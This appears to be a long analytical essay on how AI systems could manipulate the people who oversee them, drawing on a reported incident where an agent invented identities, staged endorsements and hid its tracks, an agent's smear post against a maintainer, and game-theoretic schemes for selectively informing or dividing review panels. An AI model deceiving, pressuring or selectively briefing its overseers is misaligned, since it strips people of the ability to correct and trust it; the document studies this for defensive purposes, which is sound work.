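Anthropic's replays suggest that a warning works better before an attack begins than during it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. When researchers edited its notes before the attack to warn that it might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

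Anthropic calls this "momentum" and hypothesizes that the model's notes and earlier actions imply that someone has already approved its current path. This would also explain why AISI's 16 statements had so little effect, since by then the model had planned the attack and was about to submit the code. If the hypothesis is right, a prohibition on contacting outsiders or inventing identities should be in the instructions from the start, because a correction halfway through may come too late.

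To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%. In a separate count of invented identities, Claude Opus 4.8 created one in 54 of 200 runs and influenced a human reviewer in 11. It reached its text limit in most runs, so it might have gone further with a higher limit. The rates of inventing an identity and influencing a reviewer were closer together for the other models, which suggests that a model that invents an identity usually goes on to use it on a reviewer.

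Anthropic's newer models did much better in these scenarios, but it is hard to tell whether they are better behaved or better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models considered this far more often. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its behaviour in these scenarios may not match what it would do to people it thought were real.

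When explaining why they held back, Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. A model that stops only because it cannot create a second identity may well create one where that is easier, for instance inside a company that gives each of its agents a named account.

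### What the incident shows about intent

In one respect, Mythos 5 showed intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, which requires planning towards an objective. It created several identities, timed their endorsements to look independent, and, after someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to seem harmless. Luck or habit is a poor explanation for these steps, which served a plan to make a person believe in supporters who did not exist.

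The model's plan served the task it had been given. According to Infobae, Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing its own goals, although the company described the invented identities as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its own tests. AISI similarly says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive and that deception emerged as a by-product of its persistence. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the model has a lasting aim that conflicts with its developers' wishes.

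It is much less clear whether the model believed it was deceiving anyone real. At one point in its written reasoning, it concluded that GitHub was probably genuine, but it seems to have decided that the maintainers were characters in the exercise. It described them as simulated and other people in the same conversation as real.

Järviniemi and colleagues think this was "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it carry on. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the answer that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the test's designers had planted him, although many human developers use such tools. It also argued that a proper exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not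 be one. That assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was bad, but they lacked the information about training to check this.

Most of this evidence comes from Mythos 5's own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. The Record describes one piece of outside support, from a smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. At one point the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as a sign that the reasoning was deceptive. The reasoning may well have been deceptive, but the refusal doesn't show whether Mythos 5 thought its target was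 a real person.

The distinction made no practical difference to the maintainer, who received the messages either way, but it matters to anyone who monitors an AI by reading its reasoning. An AI that convinces itself its overseers are fictional can write a manipulative plan that reads like an ordinary move in a game. In a separate incident that Anthropic investigated, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's invalid reasoning made the behaviour look acceptable.

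### Twenty thousand messages to an air-quality board

People can use AI to manufacture consensus, and the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, may have been a target. In June 2025, the board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have phased out gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. Manufacturers would have had to sell a growing share of electric models and pay fees on gas ones, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

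Before the vote, opponents sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* takes this figure from public records, and the district's staff confirmed it. An item before the board usually attracts a handful of comments. Insiders told the reporters that the messages almost certainly influenced the decision, though a district spokeswoman would not comment on that.

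The evidence does not fully support the headline. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, because CiviClick did not answer the reporters' questions. Its website offers AI help with writing custom letters in place of identical form letters. If the campaign used that tool, it could have removed one of the simplest clues to a shared origin, since a board member who receives a thousand identical letters can tell that somebody organised them.

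It is also uncertain how many senders were real and willing. The district's staff suspected something was wrong and contacted a small sample. Of the five people who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about theirs. Even if those five had been a random sample, the share of senders who had not agreed to a message could plausibly be between 15% and 95%, and people who reply may not be typical. The company's chief executive described outreach to more than half a million people in the region, which could have produced many genuine comments.

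The result has several other possible explanations. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles publicly threatened to sue if the board passed the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge*. The Southern California Gas Company, the largest gas utility in the country, openly opposed the rules at a six-hour hearing. Business representatives and local politicians also opposed them there, mostly because of the cost. The consultant who ran the CiviClick campaign said it was part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal court had also struck down a gas ban in Berkeley in 2023.

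Two of the seven members who voted no would have had to switch to reverse the result, and nobody has shown that the campaign changed any member's vote. The members may have been responding to the threat of a lawsuit, the open opposition, or their own view of the costs. The total number of comments is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 14,000 at the time of the vote, fewer than the later figure for CiviClick alone. Messages sent directly to individual board members might account for the difference.

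In this campaign, unlike the maintainer's case, people chose the target, contacted the public and arranged for the messages, and no AI had a goal of its own. But an AI with an interest in a regulator's decision could use the same method, and the board had no reliable way to tell how many independent opinions the 20,000 messages represented.

### Several AI voices and one person

In both cases the voices claimed to be human. Many overseers will instead hear from several agents that are openly AI, for example when a company has three models comment on a proposed change before an engineer approves it. Experiments suggest that the number of agents can matter even when people know the agents are AI.

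Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. The content of the conversation was the same in both cases, but participants who talked to several agents reported more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. A developer could therefore make an AI's advice more persuasive by dividing it among several speakers. The topics were matters of opinion, so the experiment does not show whether people would also abandon a correct answer to a factual question.

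In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied decisions with right answers. Participants worked on three tasks with advice from panels of AIs, which varied in size, in how much the AIs agreed, and in how human they seemed. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single AI, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, much as one ally did for Asch's participants, but wide disagreement confused people.

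This is a reason to let an overseer see disagreement between AI advisers instead of one merged recommendation. It also gives an AI with a stake in the decision a reason to prevent that disagreement, or to stage a little of it so that the panel looks independent. If one system controls all the advisers, it could have one of them raise a minor worry and then withdraw it, to make the final agreement seem hard-won.

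### Can a known AI exert social pressure?

An AI voice can exert informational influence, because people may have good reason to think its output is informative. It is less clear whether it can exert normative influence. A program cannot resent Ben for a rejection or avoid him afterwards, so he should have little to fear from going against it.

The participants in Song's experiment still reported feeling pressure. Perhaps people apply the habits of human conversation to anything that talks, even when they know it isn't a person. But by "pressure" a participant may also mean the discomfort of suspecting that she is wrong when everyone else agrees, which would be informational influence. Tsuchiya and Baba's results give some support to the informational explanation, because making the AIs seem more human did not increase the pressure to conform. So does the experiment by Venerina and colleagues,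 in which a synthetic voice had much more influence when it gave reasons. Their comparison involved only one AI voice, though, and *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* found that people became less reluctant to follow AIs as AIs made up more of the group.

A cleaner test would tell some participants that all five agents run on the same model with the same instructions. Participants who had counted the agents as five pieces of evidence should then be much less swayed, while those who simply disliked being outnumbered might conform as before. In another condition, participants could keep their answers hidden from the agents, which should weaken normative influence but not informational influence.

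In a workplace, overseers can feel social pressure from colleagues even when only AIs disagree with them. Suppose a release page, which Ben's manager can also see, shows that four AI reviewers have approved a change and only Ben has not. Ben may not care what the AI reviewers think but still worry about looking like the person who is delaying the release.

An AI can also put this kind of pressure on an overseer without faking a consensus. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, turned down a contribution from an AI agent. The agent published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and speculated about his motives. The post gave him no new evidence about the code, but it made rejecting the code a risk to his reputation. One such post is easy to dismiss, but twenty, apparently from different people, might be much harder to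 dismiss.

### Swarms and synthetic consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that AI will make large campaigns of this kind far easier to run. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, and adjust to how people respond. The agents need little human supervision and vary their tone and wording. Older networks of automated accounts tended to repeat the same messages, which made them easier to find.

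The central danger they describe is synthetic consensus. A swarm posts the same view in many communities, in language suited to each, until unconnected people seem to have reached it separately. This damages the independence that Condorcet's arithmetic requires, while appearing to add more opinions. Some real people will adopt the view and repeat it sincerely, so even removing every fake account would leave part of the false consensus in place.

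They also point out that later AI models may learn from text swarms have published. An overseer who asks an AI for a second opinion could then receive the swarm's view from a model that has no connection with the swarm and no intention to mislead.

This argument about what such systems could do is based on what their components can already do, and it does not measure how many minds a swarm would change. A sceptic can reply that people ignore most of what they read online, that organised letter-writing is much older than AI, and that many accounts achieve little if nobody trusts them. The South Coast case fits the sceptic's view fairly well, since a human campaign with a commercial tool was enough to flood a regulator, and the campaign's effect on the vote is still unknown.

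The reply is weaker where only a few people decide. A campaign to change an election has to reach a large part of the public, while one aimed at a software project may need to convince only a single maintainer. Mythos 5 used a handful of hastily created accounts. A more patient swarm could make honest, useful contributions from each account for months before asking for anything, which would give a maintainer real reasons to trust the accounts. If they all then endorsed the same flawed change, their good record would count as evidence in its favour.

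If a board learns that many of its letters may be false, it may also discount the real ones, including those from people who would have to pay for a new furnace. Two of the five people who answered the South Coast district had really sent their messages. Checking identities would help separate them from the other three, but it would not show how many people had formed their opinion independently, because thousands of real residents can sign letters that one campaign wrote for them.

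## Telling different overseers different things

An AI that invents supporters may be caught if somebody checks whether they exist. Selective disclosure carries less of that risk, since the overseers are real and everything the AI tells them may be true. Suppose an output has three weaknesses. Ana would reject it for poor security, Ben for a privacy problem and Chloe for its cost. If everyone knows about all three weaknesses, the whole panel rejects the output. If the AI tells each overseer only about the two weaknesses that person can accept, all three approve. Two people have then heard about each weakness, so the AI can truthfully say that it kept nothing from the panel as a whole.

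### A different majority each time

Under majority rule, the AI needs only two of the three overseers, and they can be a different two each time. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) shows how far a sender can exploit this. It uses Bayesian persuasion, a model in which a sender chooses what to reveal, and the receivers know how the sender chooses and draw the correct conclusions from what they hear.

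Their example can be adapted to a panel of three overseers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who each lead a team. An AI proposes a software change that will help exactly one of the teams. Each team is equally likely to benefit, and only the AI knows which one will. If the change is adopted, an overseer gains 1 point if it helps their own team and loses 1 point if it helps another. If it is rejected, each overseer loses a quarter of a point, because the current software is slightly annoying.

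Without further information, each overseer expects 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 from approving, which is worse than −1/4, so all three reject. If the AI reveals which team will benefit, only that team's leader approves, and the change fails by two votes to one. The AI can instead name a team that will not benefit, choosing at random between the two. If it says "not Ben's team", Ana and Chloe each have an even chance of gaining. They expect 0 from approving, which is better than −1/4, so both approve.

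| Team that benefits | What the AI announces | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Not Ben's, or not Chloe's | Ana and Chloe, or Ana and Ben |
| Ben's | Not Ana's, or not Chloe's | Ben and Chloe, or Ana and Ben |
| Chloe's | Not Ana's, or not Ben's | Ben and Chloe, or Ana and Chloe |

The change passes every time, although every announcement is true and everyone interprets it correctly. If the overseers' gains and losses come from the panel's decision, all three end up worse off on average than if they had rejected every change. Each gains one time in three and loses the other two, for an average of −1/3, while rejecting every change would have given an average of −1/4. Schnakenberg, in *Expert advice to a voting body*, finds that an expert's advice can lower every voter's expected payoff under a broad class of voting rules.

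A veto for each overseer would stop this scheme. An overseer approves only if her own team has at least a 3/8 chance of benefiting, and three such chances would add up to more than 1, so no single announcement can get all three to approve.

### Convincing the member who convinces the others

In the three-team example, the AI speaks to everyone at once. A sponsor who can choose whom to brief has more options, which *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) analyses. The sponsor wants a committee to approve a project and has a detailed report on it. Each member either gains or loses from the project and can find out which by reading the report, but reading takes effort. The sponsor decides who receives the report and in what order.

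Suppose a member gains or loses 1 if a project is approved, and reading a report on it reduces her payoff by 0.1. Without a report, she approves the project if she thinks she has at least a 50% chance of gaining. With a report available, she reads it if she puts that chance between 10% and 90%, rejects the project without reading if the chance is below 10%, and approves it without reading if the chance is above 90%.

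Now suppose Ana and Ben must both approve a project. Ana has a 40% chance of gaining and Ben a 30% chance, and any project that benefits Ben also benefits Ana. Neither would approve without reading the report. If both read it, the project passes 30% of the time. If only Ana reads it, her approval raises Ben's chance of gaining to 0.3/0.4 = 75%, so he approves too, and the project passes 40% of the time. Ben is behaving sensibly, but in a quarter of the cases he approves, he would have refused if he had read the report.

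Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The sponsor sets it up by choosing the first reader, whereas some cascades form when judges happen to see one another's verdicts.

The scheme depends on shared interests. If Ben could infer nothing about his own gains from Ana's, the sponsor would have to convince them separately, and the project would pass only 12% of the time. This dependence is a problem for panels that check an AI's work for flaws, because their members mostly want the same thing. Each member therefore has good reason to trust a colleague who has read the evidence, so the AI has good reason to brief only one of them.

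A more favourable overseer can be less useful to the sponsor. If Ana's chance of gaining were 70% instead of 40%, her approval would raise Ben's chance only to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. He would no longer follow her, so the sponsor would have to let him read the report, and the project's chance of passing would fall to 30%. If her chance were above 90%, she wouldn't read the report, so he would learn nothing from her approval.

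Adding an overseer with a veto can also help the sponsor. Suppose Ben has only an 8% chance of gaining from the project. Alone, he would not read the report, so the project would never pass. If Ana, who has a 15% chance, joins him, she reads it, and her approval raises his chance to 53%. The pair approve 15% of projects.

The voting rule changes whom the sponsor should brief. For example, five overseers might have chances of 80%, 60%, 40%, 30% and 20% of gaining from a project, and any project that benefits one of them also benefits everyone with a higher chance. They can see who has read the report and what that person concluded.

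| Approvals needed | Best overseer to brief | Chance that the project passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | The one with an 80% chance | 80% |
| 4 of 5 | The one with a 60% chance | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | The one with a 40% chance | 40% |

In each case the sponsor picks the most favourable overseer whose approval will still persuade enough of the others. Under majority rule, that person is neither the swing voter (the one with a 40% chance) nor the hardest to please. An organisation that watched only its swing voter for signs of pressure would therefore miss the pressure on the overseer the sponsor picked.

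The sponsor can do even better by leaving overseers unsure who has read the report. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 40% chance of gaining from the project, which rises to 75% if the other gains. If the sponsor openly briefs one of them, the project passes 40% of the time. Now suppose the sponsor secretly briefs Ana a third of the time, Ben a third of the time and nobody otherwise. An overseer who receives no report approves because the other is likely enough to have read one. The project then passes 60% of the time, and in more than half of those cases neither overseer has read the report.

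Caillaud and Tirole assume that anyone who reads the report learns the truth from it. But an AI that writes the report can slant it, and Ana's approval would then be weaker evidence than Ben thinks.

### What private messages add

A sender who must address all overseers at once cannot tell one something that would put off another. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, construct a case where this restriction determines whether the sender can win. Seven voters decide by majority, so the sender needs four votes. Three states are equally likely. For each state, a different pair of voters gains half a point each from approving in that state and loses a full point each from approving in either of the others. The seventh voter gains half a point from approving in any state.

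The sender always fails with one public message. The first pair will approve only if they think the first state is at least two-thirds likely, and the second pair only if they think the second state is. The two states can't both be that likely, so a public message can win at most three votes, from one pair and the seventh voter.

With private messages, the sender always succeeds. In each state, it recommends approval to the three voters who gain from it and gets the fourth vote by recommending approval to one of the four who lose, chosen at random. A voter in the first pair hears this recommendation every time in the first state and a quarter of the time in each of the others. When she hears it, the first state is two-thirds likely, so her expected gain from approval is 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 = 0, and she is just willing to approve.

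Private messages can also weaken a veto. In the example of the three teams, the AI could write to each leader separately, recommending approval to all three five times out of six and otherwise only to the leader whose team benefits. A leader who receives the recommendation has a 3/8 chance that her team gains, so she expects 3/8 − 5/8 = −1/4 from approving, the same as from rejecting. If leaders approve when the two options are equally good for them, the change passes 83% of the time. With a public announcement, it would never pass.

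Ana can protect herself by considering what her colleagues' approval would imply. Her approval matters only if Ben and Chloe also approve, and they both approve equally often whichever team benefits. Their approval is therefore no evidence about whether her own team benefits, and she should reject. A veto protects this panel only if its members reason this way about each other's approval.

It is also easier for a sender to work out what to say when the messages are private. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a sender can find the best private scheme in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For public messages, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think false. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) shows that the public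 problem remains hard even if the sender settles for a nearly optimal scheme and the voters tolerate slightly bad advice.

These results describe worst cases as the numbers of voters and states grow, so they offer little protection to a small panel. The three-team example is small enough to solve by hand.

### One demanding overseer and a lobbyist

If a sender must speak publicly, the panel can use its decision rule to get more information from the sender. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) studies a committee facing a lobbyist who wants a policy enacted whether it is good or bad. The lobbyist first reveals some evidence to all the members, who may then investigate further at their own expense before voting.

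Akkar proves that the committee does best by letting its most demanding member decide alone. No other voting rule leads to fewer bad policies being enacted, fewer good ones being blocked or less effort for the members. This is because a lobbyist provides only as much evidence as it needs to win. Suppose 30% of proposals are good, and the deciding member approves a proposal once she is 50% sure it is good. The lobbyist can arrange its evidence so that she approves every good proposal and 43% of the bad ones. If she needs to be 90% sure, it has to reveal more, and only 5% of the bad ones pass.

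This result is compatible with the case for asking several people because the two arguments concern different sources of information. Condorcet's jurors each bring their own evidence, while Akkar's dictator gets everything she needs from the lobbyist. Akkar's result therefore depends on the evidence being public and impossible for the lobbyist to falsify. Unanimity also makes the most demanding member decisive, and Akkar notes that earlier research found it had a similar advantage when the sender communicates publicly, but not necessarily when the sender can tell members different things. If an AI can mislead the dictator in private, the panel has no other safeguard.

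### Models that learn whom to mislead

The theory assumes a sender that already knows how to exploit differences between people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a language model can learn to do this from ratings. They trained models, mainly the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users.

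In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful temptations, such as drug use. Susceptible users rated it well if it encouraged them, while the others preferred sound advice. Background information gave the model clues about which kind of user it was talking to. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour and give everyone else sound advice.

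Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as before training. Filtering the training data sometimes made the problem worse. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

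Developers train on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users of the Meta AI chatbot will react to a reply with "Love". The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users seldom react to refusals that way. The developers combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

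Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't tell people apart. They trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly, and compared its answers with the community's verdicts.

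When the users' wishes were hidden during training, the model became more lenient with everyone. For every ten percentage points that Zhang and colleagues added to the share of users who wanted validation, the rate at which the model cleared people who were at fault rose by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Training raised that rate by 11 points for people who asked for the truth and by 13 for those who made no request.

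When the training conversations stated each user's wishes, the model mostly tailored its verdicts to them. It told at least 96% of the users who wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and became stricter with others who were at fault. For a panel, this suggests that hiding overseers' identities prevents such tailoring, but that a few raters who reward flattery could still lower the quality of what every other rater receives. If reviewers are named, an AI could also learn their preferences from their past comments.

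The reward models used in training may add their own biases. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared how several of them scored identical replies when the description of the user changed. One gave its highest scores to replies to distressed, vulnerable users, while another gave those replies its lowest scores. A developer could therefore unintentionally train a model to treat some people differently, and the direction of the bias would depend on which reward model it chose.

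Models can exploit what they know about someone without special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not normally recommend. Fourteen complied, while GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the hidden goal in at most about 2% of its replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or money troubles as an argument. In one case, a customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the instruction, but when given the instruction, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

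Jiang and colleagues then trained classifiers that recognised such replies with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. This is useful when a reply contains an exploitative argument, but it would not help with Ana, Ben and Chloe's three weaknesses, because each message is unobjectionable and the problem appears only when someone compares them.

In all these experiments, a model dealt with one person at a time. The experiments show models treating people differently according to what the models know about them, which is the main skill a model would need to split a panel. None of them shows a model splitting a panel to win a vote.

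### Gaining from a divided panel

An AI can sometimes benefit just because its overseers disagree. Suppose an AI tool already in use has a serious fault, and a four-member safety committee needs three votes to suspend it. If all four members see the evidence and each has an 80% chance of voting to suspend, the chance of suspension is 82%. If the AI shows the evidence to only two members, and the other two each have just a 10% chance of voting to suspend, the chance of suspension drops to 12%.

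A deadlock helps the AI here because the tool keeps running by default. If the tool needed three votes to stay in use, the same divided committee would keep it only 30% of the time. Delay can also help the AI, for instance when a change takes effect automatically unless someone blocks it within a week.

A sender can divide a committee without lying by showing half its members the evidence and the other half nothing. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (2022) proves that this creates the most disagreement possible, measured by the variance of the members' beliefs, in an even-sized group of rational people who start with the same beliefs. If the members start out thinking a fault is as likely as not, half become certain whether there is one and the rest stay at 50%. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) works out what a sender can achieve when its only aim is to drive two people's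 beliefs apart.

More often, an AI would create disagreement among its overseers to win a vote. *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers* (Jeong, 2017) shows that an expert can get the result they want by either dividing or uniting the voters' opinions. The voters may disregard their own information even though they know the expert is biased.

An AI can divide a panel by discrediting a dissenter. If Chloe objects to an output, the AI might remind Ana and Ben of two of her earlier objections that were mistaken. The reminder may be accurate and even relevant. But if the AI leaves out the five times she was right, her colleagues will give her objection too little weight, even though she still has her vote. A panel whose members doubt one another may also ask the AI to settle their disputes, much as Chiang's groups let an algorithm break ties.

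There is very little direct evidence that AI systems do any of this deliberately. The models of divided groups describe idealised senders, and the experiments on targeting had no panel to divide. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post tried to discredit someone who had rejected its work, but it was not trying to split the votes of a group of overseers.

Disagreement can also be a side effect of seeking approval. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) models voters who tend to believe what they want to be true. A sender who tries only to maximise the chance of approval may aim its message at the median voter, and when the voters' preferences are spread evenly around the median, this produces the greatest possible polarisation. Even a sharp split in a panel over an AI's report is therefore not enough to show that the report was meant to cause one.

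### Does the sender have to keep its word?

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation, and that the receivers know the rule. Akkar's lobbyist needs this commitment. Without it, the lobbyist would want to present favourable evidence even after learning that a policy was bad, and a dictator who expected this would ignore the evidence.

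Commitment matters much less in the three-team example, because every permitted announcement wins two votes and the AI never gains by breaking its rule. Schnakenberg's *The downsides of information transmission and voting* reaches a similar conclusion about cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and bind nobody. An expert may persuade voters this way even when all or most of them would be better off if the expert stayed silent.

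A trained AI may come closer to commitment than a human lobbyist does, because its habits stay roughly fixed between updates and overseers who keep records can learn them. Overseers who don't know its habits are not necessarily safer. If Ana, Ben and Chloe believed whatever they heard, the AI would only need to tell each of them that their own team would benefit.

Real overseers also make mistakes, so a sender that relies on people being barely willing to approve has little margin for error. Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers who tend to choose the better option but sometimes don't. In their version of the three-team example, the two approving voters have an expected gain of only 0.05. If the voters chose as randomly as the receivers in another of the paper's examples, the same announcements would win a majority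 only about 39% of the time.

Private evidence offers limited protection against persuasion, at least in theory. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) shows that in large elections where voters have information of their own, a persuader who provides additional information can still achieve any outcome in some equilibrium. There may be other equilibria in which the voters resist, and the result may not apply to a panel of three.

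### Comparing notes

Many of these schemes fail if the overseers talk to each other, but some still work. In the three-team example, talking doesn't help, because everyone has already heard the same announcement. The teams would have to agree to reject anything that helps only one of them, or insist on knowing which one.

The seven-voter scheme is much more fragile. If all seven share their messages, they can work out the state, and the fourth approver withdraws. The original scheme also fails if only the two members of each pair talk to each other, because a voter who received a recommendation when her partner did not knows that she is the one the sender is deceiving. The sender can adapt by treating each pair as a unit and recommending approval to a second pair half the time. It then wins 50% of the time, compared with 100% if nobody talks and 0% if everybody does. *Persuading Communicating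 Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) finds that under limited sharing, the sender can often do as well as if the voters never spoke.

Caillaud and Tirole's schemes differ in the same way. Keeping Ana and Ben each unsure whether the other has read the report stops working as soon as they ask each other. Openly briefing Ana alone can still work however much they talk, because once she has read the report and likes the project, she wants Ben's approval as much as the sponsor does and has no reason to suggest that he read the report himself.

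Conversation therefore exposes contradictions but also lets the AI reach people through colleagues they trust. A shared log of the AI's messages would let overseers look for contradictions without relying on one another's accounts. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) models a sender whose messages people pass on only if the messages persuade them. A sender that cares only about the average number of people it persuades usually does at least as well by addressing everyone publicly, because messages that spread through a network reach people who already agree at least as often as they reach sceptics. Spreading messages through the network can work better when sceptics have many more connections than believers. Zhang's networks are infinitely large, but a similar pattern can arise in a small panel if everyone consults a cautious specialist like Dev before voting.

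## How influence spreads through an organisation

By the time a panel votes on an AI's output, staff who have no vote have usually handled it. An engineer may ask the AI to summarise a week of test results, a product manager may copy the summary into a planning document, and a lawyer may base a risk note on that document. The panel members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, may read only the risk note. The AI can then influence their decision without sending them any messages, so a shared log of its messages to the panel would not show that influence.

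### Persuaded colleagues and shared tools

Suppose ten employees all believe that a new AI system is safe to connect to customer data. The AI may have convinced one of them, who then convinced the others, or all ten may have asked the same AI separately and never discussed it with each other.

Persuasion from person to person is slow and can fail at every step. If each employee convinces the next half the time, a false claim survives four steps about 6% of the time. A shared AI tool can give the same false claim to everyone who asks, on the same day. Keeping employees apart while they form their opinions helps prevent them from persuading one another, but it doesn't stop the tool from misleading them all. It could even make matters worse if people who can't ask a colleague ask the AI instead.

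A survey of the ten employees would not show which of these had happened. As Bhadra and Schweinberger explain in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), when two people hold the same view at one point in time, either may have influenced the other, or something unobserved may have influenced both. To tell these apart, an organisation would need to know at least who came to the view first and who had asked the AI about it.

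AI tools may already be replacing some conversation between colleagues. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that some of the company's staff collaborated less with colleagues as they worked more with Claude, and that some worried about becoming less able to supervise its output.

### A model of repeated averaging

In the simplest model of persuasion in a group, each opinion is a number, and people repeatedly average their own opinion with those of the colleagues they listen to. This is usually called the DeGroot model, after the statistician Morris DeGroot.

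Let opinions about an output run from 0 (certainly flawed) to 100 (certainly sound). Dev, the security specialist who has no vote, gives 80% of the weight to his own view and 10% each to Ben's and Chloe's. Ben and Chloe each weight their own view and Dev's equally. Suppose the AI has convinced Dev that a flawed output is sound, while Ben and Chloe are sure it is flawed. In each round, all three update their opinions at the same time.

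| Round | Dev | Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 74 | 65 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| Long run | 71.4 | 71.4 |

The final opinion is a weighted average of the three starting opinions, and the weights depend on who listens to whom. If Dev's weight is d and each colleague's is b, then b = 0.5b + 0.1d, because Ben keeps half of his own weight and receives a tenth of Dev's. This gives b = 0.2d. The three weights add up to 1, so d + 0.4d = 1. Dev's starting opinion therefore has a weight of 71%, and Ben's and Chloe's have 14% each.

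Convincing Dev moves the group five times as far as convincing Ben. If the AI convinced both Ben and Chloe but not Dev, their opinions would fall back to 28.6 after enough discussion. If they approve anything above 50, the AI gains more from convincing Dev, a specialist without a vote, than from convincing both voters. But if Ben and Chloe are convinced and decide before talking to Dev, they will approve.

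Dev's influence depends partly on his position and partly on how little he listens. If he gave half his weight to his colleagues, as they give half of theirs to him, his share would fall from 71% to 50%. The medical reviewers who changed their scores least were also the most cited, so a person at the centre of a real network may well be hard to persuade.

An AI that writes to Dev every week can gradually change his colleagues' opinions as well as his own. Suppose all three people start at 0, and Dev moves 10% of his weight from his own view to the AI's summaries, which always rate the output at 100. Ben and Chloe never read the summaries, but their opinions still pass 50 in the twelfth round. All three people end up at 100, because the AI is the only member of the network that never changes its position. If Ben and Chloe also moved 10% of their weight from their own views to the AI, all three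 would pass 50 in the seventh round.

### What averaging leaves out

Real people would not drift all the way to 100 so reliably. In the model, nobody runs a new test, notices that the summaries never change, or stops trusting Dev after he makes a mistake. Ben also counts Dev's opinion again in every round, even when Dev has learned nothing new, whereas a more careful Ben would count it once. The model contains no facts about the output, so the group moves towards a true belief in the same way as towards a false one.

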